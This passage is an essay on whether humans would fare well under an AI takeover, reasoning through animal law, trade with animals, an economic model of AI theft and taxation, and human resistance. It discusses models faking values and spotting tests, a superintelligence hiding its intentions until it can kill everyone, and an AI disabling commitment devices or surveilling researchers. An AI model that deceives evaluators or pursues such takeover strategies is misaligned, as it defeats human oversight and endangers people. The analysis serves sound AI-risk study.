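Developers now publish documents that describe how their models should behave. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to care about the people it deals with and the people its actions affect. It also lists the welfare of animals and of all sentient beings among many values to weigh, but does not specify their weights. Anthropic is therefore asking for partial concern for animals. OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on models following instructions within set limits. Its 2025 version told models not to act directly to benefit humanity unless someone asked them to. A model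 with few aims of its own may be less likely to take over, but if it did, it might care less about humans.

A model that can recite such a document, or even act on it every day, may still have other motives. Carlsmith said in the interview that a model's values are the criteria that determine which plans it pursues, and that its words may not reflect them, because training can make a model say almost anything its developers want to hear. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue in If Anyone Builds It that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice, since it could have many reasons for acting that way.

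Questionnaires have further weaknesses. Jotautaitė and colleagues assume that the models' training data included the psychological surveys they used, so the models may have learned which answers sound ethical. Models can also recognize a test. When Højmark and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the prompt that users and the grader wanted different things, it treated the contrast as a test and sided with the users, so the researchers changed models' beliefs through training instead.

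No developer can give an AI a real chance to take over, see what it does to people, and retrain it if the result is bad. Patel proposed staging chances to take over and training models to refuse them, as parents teach a child not to hit a younger sibling. Carlsmith replied that a sophisticated AI hiding its values could tell a staged chance from a real one.

Højmark and colleagues' method could at least make concern harder to fake in tests. A researcher could teach one copy of a model that graders reward sparing a weaker agent, teach another that graders reward sacrificing it, and compare how often each copy spares the agent. If the second copy still spared the agent when it had little to gain from the sacrifice, that would be better evidence of concern than anything the model said about itself.

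## Whether law, trade and the power to resist would protect humans

An AI might leave humans alone for reasons other than concern. People who care nothing about a shopkeeper still usually pay for what they take, because the shopkeeper can call the police and because they want the shop to be open next week. AI systems are starting out in a world full of such arrangements. Humans own nearly everything, sign the contracts, elect the legislatures and can sue, which puts them in a position no animal has ever been in.

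### Animals before the law

Under the law, animals are mostly property. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American group, has tried for over a decade to change this through habeas corpus, a procedure that lets a prisoner ask a court whether a detention is lawful. In October 2026 it lost a case on behalf of five elephants at the Pittsburgh Zoo. Kunselman (2026), in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh*, held for Pennsylvania's Superior Court that the elephants were "chattels", or movable property, and had no right to habeas corpus. The ruling adopted the opinion of a lower-court judge, who called elephants remarkable but found that they were not persons, a category that under Pennsylvania law includes corporations, partnerships and trusts.

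Michigan's highest court turned down an appeal on behalf of zoo chimpanzees in July (Pluta, 2026, *MI Supreme Court denies appeal on behalf of chimps in UP zoo*). Hawaii's Supreme Court heard arguments in November about Mari and Vaigai, two elephants at the Honolulu Zoo. Their lawyers object to a 1.5-acre enclosure for animals that could roam 6,400 acres in the wild (Angarone, 2026, *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Should Be Freed From Captivity*). The law gives standing to companies, which feel nothing, but generally not to elephants, which feel a good deal, so standing seems to depend more on what is useful to the people who make the law than on who can suffer.

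Every American state prohibits cruelty to animals, but the Animal Welfare Institute's *Legal Protections for Animals on Farms* counts 37 states that exempt common farming practices unless a law specifically forbids them. A farmer may castrate a piglet without anesthesia, while someone who did the same to a dog could face criminal charges. Federal law has similar gaps. The Animal Welfare Act excludes animals raised for food and fiber, as the Congressional Research Service (2008) notes, and the law on humane slaughter covers all livestock except poultry, according to USDA's *Humane Methods of Slaughter Act*. Poultry make up 98% of the land animals that Americans raise for food.

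*Beyond the Law* (1996), a law review article, found that seventeen states had added these exemptions in the previous ten years, four of them in the last year. It inferred from this that some ordinary farming might have been illegal before. Legislators may only have wanted to prevent lawsuits that would have failed anyway, but in either case they resolved the uncertainty in favor of farmers.

New Jersey instead told its agriculture department to write standards for humane treatment. The department exempted "routine husbandry practices", which it defined as whatever veterinary schools, agricultural colleges and farm advisers commonly taught. An animal protection society sued, and the court struck down the exemption. It also struck down a rule that let farmers dock cows' tails, because the department had not shown that docking was humane. The department then rewrote some of its rules, but farmers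 may still trim hens' beaks if they follow the egg industry's own guidelines.

Laws like these follow the interests of the people who wrote them quite closely. They forbid cruelty that nobody profits from, such as stabbing animals with pitchforks, and mostly allow cruelty that makes food cheaper. But people sometimes pass laws that cost them money. California's Proposition 12 also covers pork, including pork from other states, and producers challenged it up to the US Supreme Court, where they lost in 2023. They then asked Congress to override it, which Humane World for Animals' *In win for animals, the Save Our Bacon Act is excluded* calls a last-ditch effort. The compromise farm bill that congressional leaders released on December 6, 2026 leaves out the override, according to SEJ's *Congress Forges Compromise To Get Farm Bill Near Finish Line* (2026).

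Even these successes depended on rights that humans held. In the European case about cages, the people behind the petition sued the Commission, and Økologisk Nu reports that they won because it had neglected a duty under the rules on citizens' initiatives. The hens had no legal claim of their own, and the law helps animals when some humans use their own power against other humans on the animals' behalf. Humans under AI might find similar champions if AIs disagreed about how to treat them. Humans would start in a better position because they already hold rights in their own names, but those rights would do little to protect them unless somebody enforced them.

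### Whether AIs would keep human law

The economist Robin Hanson suggested in 2009 that AIs might enforce human rights for their own benefit. He compared a future run by far more capable robots to a country where someone plans to retire. A retiree has little to sell and mainly needs the people there to respect property. Robots would need law to keep the peace among themselves, and if the same law covered humans, a robot that robbed humans would undermine a system it relied on.

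Farming exemptions are a reason to doubt that law would protect humans. Most states let farmers do things to pigs that would be crimes if done to dogs, and this has not made dogs less safe. An exception does not weaken the rest of a law if everyone can see where it ends, and the line between AIs and humans would be about as clear as the line between dogs and pigs. People have also denied legal protection to other people. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but six years later the army removed most of the Cherokee who were still there. The removal did not make white settlers' own property less secure.

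Robbing humans would be riskier for AIs whose property was entangled with human property. If AIs held shares in companies that humans partly owned, or had lent humans money, confiscation would hurt some AIs as well. However, AIs could separate their affairs from human ones first, which might take years but would not be especially hard.

### Trading with ants

Humans might also be safe if they were worth trading with. A common reply is that humans don't trade with ants, but Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, argues in *We don't trade with ants* (2023) that this is a poor comparison, because ants could do plenty of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes. A colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, or roughly $3 worth of sugar. Grace guesses, from the time meat ants take to strip a carcass, that a colony could carry off about 70 grams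 a day, more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. The colony might do this for $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour.

People can't take this work by force, since robbing ants yields only dirt and crumbs. Grace thinks trade fails because people cannot tell ants what they want or promise them anything in return, and because an ant may not remember a commitment it made five minutes ago. Even a very simple deal, in which ants left the kitchen and people put a plate of honey in the garden instead of killing them, would benefit both sides. An AI could talk to humans, so communication would not be an obstacle.

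People do trade with at least one wild animal. In parts of Africa, birds called honeyguides lead people to bees' nests. The people smoke out the bees and take the honey, and the birds eat the wax. Honey hunters in northern Mozambique summon the birds with a special call they learned from their fathers. This supports Grace's point about communication, but the birds do not always get good terms. Hadza hunters in Tanzania often burn or bury the leftover wax, apparently to keep the birds hungry enough to guide them again. In some places where people can buy sugar, the partnership has died out.

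Communication also makes threats possible. Someone who could ask ants to clean a pipe could also threaten to damage their nest if they refused. Slaveholders could talk to the people they enslaved, and largely used speech to give them orders.

Grace concedes that humans will at some point be less useful to AI than ants could be to humans. She adds that even a creature with no skills can offer to move out of the way. That offer has value only if the stronger party would find it harder to remove the creature by force than to make a deal.

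### Stealing, taxing and paying in advance

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) examines how far self-interest would restrain an AI that gives human welfare no weight. Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, imagines an AI that wants zinc to make paperclips and can either buy it from the humans who own it or steal it. The AI will buy the zinc if humans can punish theft, for example by cutting off its electricity, and would lose less by punishing theft than by tolerating it.

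Thompson then makes the AI too strong to punish but gives it rivals, each in control of its own territory. An AI that steals everything gets *S* in the first year. Some people then flee to a rival, so it gets only a smaller amount, *s*, in each later year. If it skims, taking little enough that people stay, it gets *T* every year. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value to the AI of a tonne of zinc next year compared with a tonne now. Skimming is at least as good as stealing if

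*T* / (1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s* / (1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*).

Suppose stealing yields 100 tonnes in the first year and 10 in each later year, while skimming yields 40 every year. The AI will skim if it values a tonne next year at least two-thirds as much as a tonne now, as almost any human investor would.

Competition among egg producers makes things worse for hens, because shoppers, not hens, choose between farms. In Thompson's model, competition among AIs helps humans, the weaker party, because they can leave. This protection depends on some rival AI taking less from them, and it disappears if the AIs agree to return people who flee, or if one AI rules everywhere.

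Thompson argues that even a single AI would not take everything. People who lose all they produce have little reason to produce more, so a patient AI would take only a share, like a tax. The same inequality applies, with *T* now the yearly tax and *s* what the AI can still take once people produce little. The economist Mancur Olson used this reasoning to explain why a warlord who settles in one place robs people less thoroughly than a roving bandit. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He warns that training AIs to care only about the short term, which some researchers have proposed as a safety measure, could make a powerful AI more inclined to steal.

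Beekeepers went through a similar change. For centuries, Europeans often killed a colony with sulfur fumes to get its honey. Hives with removable frames, which spread after the 1850s, let beekeepers take some of the honey and leave the bees enough for the winter, or feed them sugar syrup instead. But a farmer who raises chickens for meat also has a lasting interest in what the flock produces, and still sends every bird to slaughter at about six weeks, because a new chick would gain more weight from the same feed. An AI's interest in human output would likewise protect a particular person only while that person was worth more to it alive.

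Thompson accepts that an AI might enslave humans. He argues that a patient AI would still give them food, healthcare and education if this made them more productive, and would have no reason for gratuitous cruelty. Egg producers likewise feed and vaccinate caged hens to keep them productive. Nothing in Thompson's model would lead the AI to give humans comfort or freedom that did not increase output.

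In the harshest case Thompson considers, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no interest in future output. Humans move first. If they produce a surplus, the AI steals it. If they produce only enough to live on, stealing is hardly worth the effort, and the AI can either ignore them or pay in advance for zinc they have yet to produce. Let *E* be what it gains from buying the zinc, *I* what it gains from ignoring humans, and β a discount for having to wait. It pays in advance if

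β × *E* ≥ *I*.

If *E* is 10 and *I* is 8, the AI will pay as long as waiting reduces the value of the deal by no more than a fifth. The idea comes from economist Peter Leeson's research on precolonial west central Africa, where traders strong enough to rob villages sometimes paid in advance for goods the villagers had yet to produce.

The threat to produce so little works only if humans act together. Thompson treats humanity as a single player, but an AI could offer extra food to anyone who kept working, and some people would accept. In this version of the model, the AI also cannot force people to work. The history of west central Africa is a reason to doubt that assumption, because the region supplied more captives to the Atlantic slave trade than any other.

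### What humans would have to sell

In all of Thompson's main cases, humans make something the AI wants. He defends this assumption with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. An AI might be better than humans at mining zinc but have an even larger advantage in designing spacecraft. Any computing time it used for zinc would be lost to spacecraft, so it would do better to leave the mining to humans.

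The AI could avoid this choice by building simple mining robots that needed little of its attention. Suppose a person mines $5 worth of zinc a day but uses land, food and energy that would earn the AI $50 a day if it gave them to robots. Replacing the person would gain the AI $45 a day. Comparative advantage implies that there is some wage at which humans are worth hiring, but that wage may be too low to live on, as it was for horses.

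Humans can also withhold only what they have yet to produce. If they refused to mine zinc, an AI with enough robots could mine it without their cooperation. It could also take land, water and sunlight, which it might want more than anything humans make.

Thompson discusses a self-sufficient AI only briefly. It would have little reason to steal, but its industry might do humans great harm. He suggests that humans could bribe it to do less harm, and argues that the worse the harm, the more incentive they would have to find a way to pay. But a stronger incentive to pay does not give anyone more to pay with. The snails of Lake Pețea, for example, had nothing to offer the people who were pumping out the water, even though they stood to lose everything.

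### The power to resist

Humans with nothing to sell might still be able to fight. War destroys things that both sides want, so an AI might prefer to offer humans a settlement. One participant in an online debate about negotiating with AI pointed out that the offer would also be limited, because the AI would not concede more than it would lose by exterminating them. The offer might be too small to live on. Even at the population density of Bangladesh, humanity would need about 6 million square kilometers, or more than 4% of the world's land. Killing everyone with engineered diseases might take far fewer resources than the AI would give up by leaving humans that much land.

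Resistance adds two terms to the trade-off rule. Let *K* be what the AI would lose by attacking humans, and *R* what it expects to lose by leaving them free to act against it. It spares them only if

*w* × *B* + *K* > *C* + *R*.

For cows, *K* and *R* are both close to zero. Farmers remove calves' horns partly so that cattle can't injure people, but nobody worries that cows will overthrow humans. Humans, however, might build a second superintelligence, so Soares counts their abilities as a reason for an AI to kill them. For humans, *R* could therefore be much larger than anything the AI would lose by leaving Earth habitable.

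Some kinds of strength are safer for humans to have than others. Living in scattered, hard-to-reach places would raise *K* without threatening the AI much. Chip factories and skilled AI researchers would mainly raise *R*. An AI could reduce *R* without killing anyone by closing the factories and watching the researchers, much as a farmer dehorns a cow instead of killing it. Humans would then be less of a threat, but they would also be less able to make the AI keep its promises.

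A settlement could also break down because the AI was getting stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because a side whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep honoring today's terms when it no longer has to. An AI might concede a tenth of the Earth while humans could still destroy its data centers, then take the land back after it had built others in space. Humans who foresaw this would be tempted to attack early, and an AI that expected this would be tempted to attack first. A device that destroyed something valuable if the AI broke its word would help, but only until the AI found a way to disable it.

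### Resistance and the death toll

People disagree about whether a takeover would meet any resistance. Levin thinks desperate resistance would make an AI more likely to exterminate humans, and compares human defenses to hospitals in a pandemic. Hospitals keep deaths low until they are full, but then the death rate can rise more than tenfold. By this analogy, once an AI had overcome armies, power grids and supply chains, little would be left to keep people alive.

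Levin gives a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. His estimate that 89% of people would die after a takeover seems to assume that every takeover leads to one of the first two outcomes, and that about half of people die in the second. But a takeover in which hardly anyone died would fall under the third outcome. If such takeovers made up 10 of its 63 percentage points, the expected share of people who die after a takeover would fall to about 70%.

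AI could take over with few deaths. Governments and companies might hand it more and more decisions because it made better ones, until soldiers, police and power stations all depended on it. People who wanted to resist would then need the cooperation of the systems they were resisting. The AI would have little reason to kill them for its own safety, although industrial expansion could still kill them later.

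Yudkowsky also expects little resistance but thinks almost everyone would die. He has argued that a superintelligence would hide its intentions until it could kill everyone at nearly the same moment. Greenblatt's estimates fall between these views, since he expects many people to survive the takeover itself.

Resistance is most useful to humans when it can prevent a takeover, and most dangerous to them when they can hurt an AI but not stop it. Wolves were in roughly the latter position when they killed enough sheep to provoke an extermination campaign that they could not stop.

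### Once an AI no longer needs humans

Institutions can restrain even an AI that doesn't care about humans at all. They can also make partial concern more effective. A rule that bound every AI, like an animal welfare law that binds every farmer, could let AIs with a little concern for humans act on it without being at a competitive disadvantage.

Thompson finds it reassuring that the worst outcome requires three things to go wrong together: humans cannot punish the AI, they have nowhere to flee, and the AI is impatient. But an AI that could do without human work would weaken all three protections. Robots able to replace every miner could also guard the power stations and stop humans from cutting off the electricity. Rival AIs would have no reason to compete for people whose work they did not need. Even a very patient AI would have no future human output to protect. Institutions therefore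 offer the most protection before a takeover, while AI still depends on humans and humans can use the law to limit the control it gets.

Some laws might survive anyway if the AI cared enough to keep them. America's wild horses have had legal protection since 1971, although they can neither enforce it nor offer much in return. In 2004 Congress allowed the government to sell some older horses without restrictions, so buyers could send them to slaughter. Lawmakers have since blocked sales for slaughter mainly through clauses in spending bills, which they have to renew each year.
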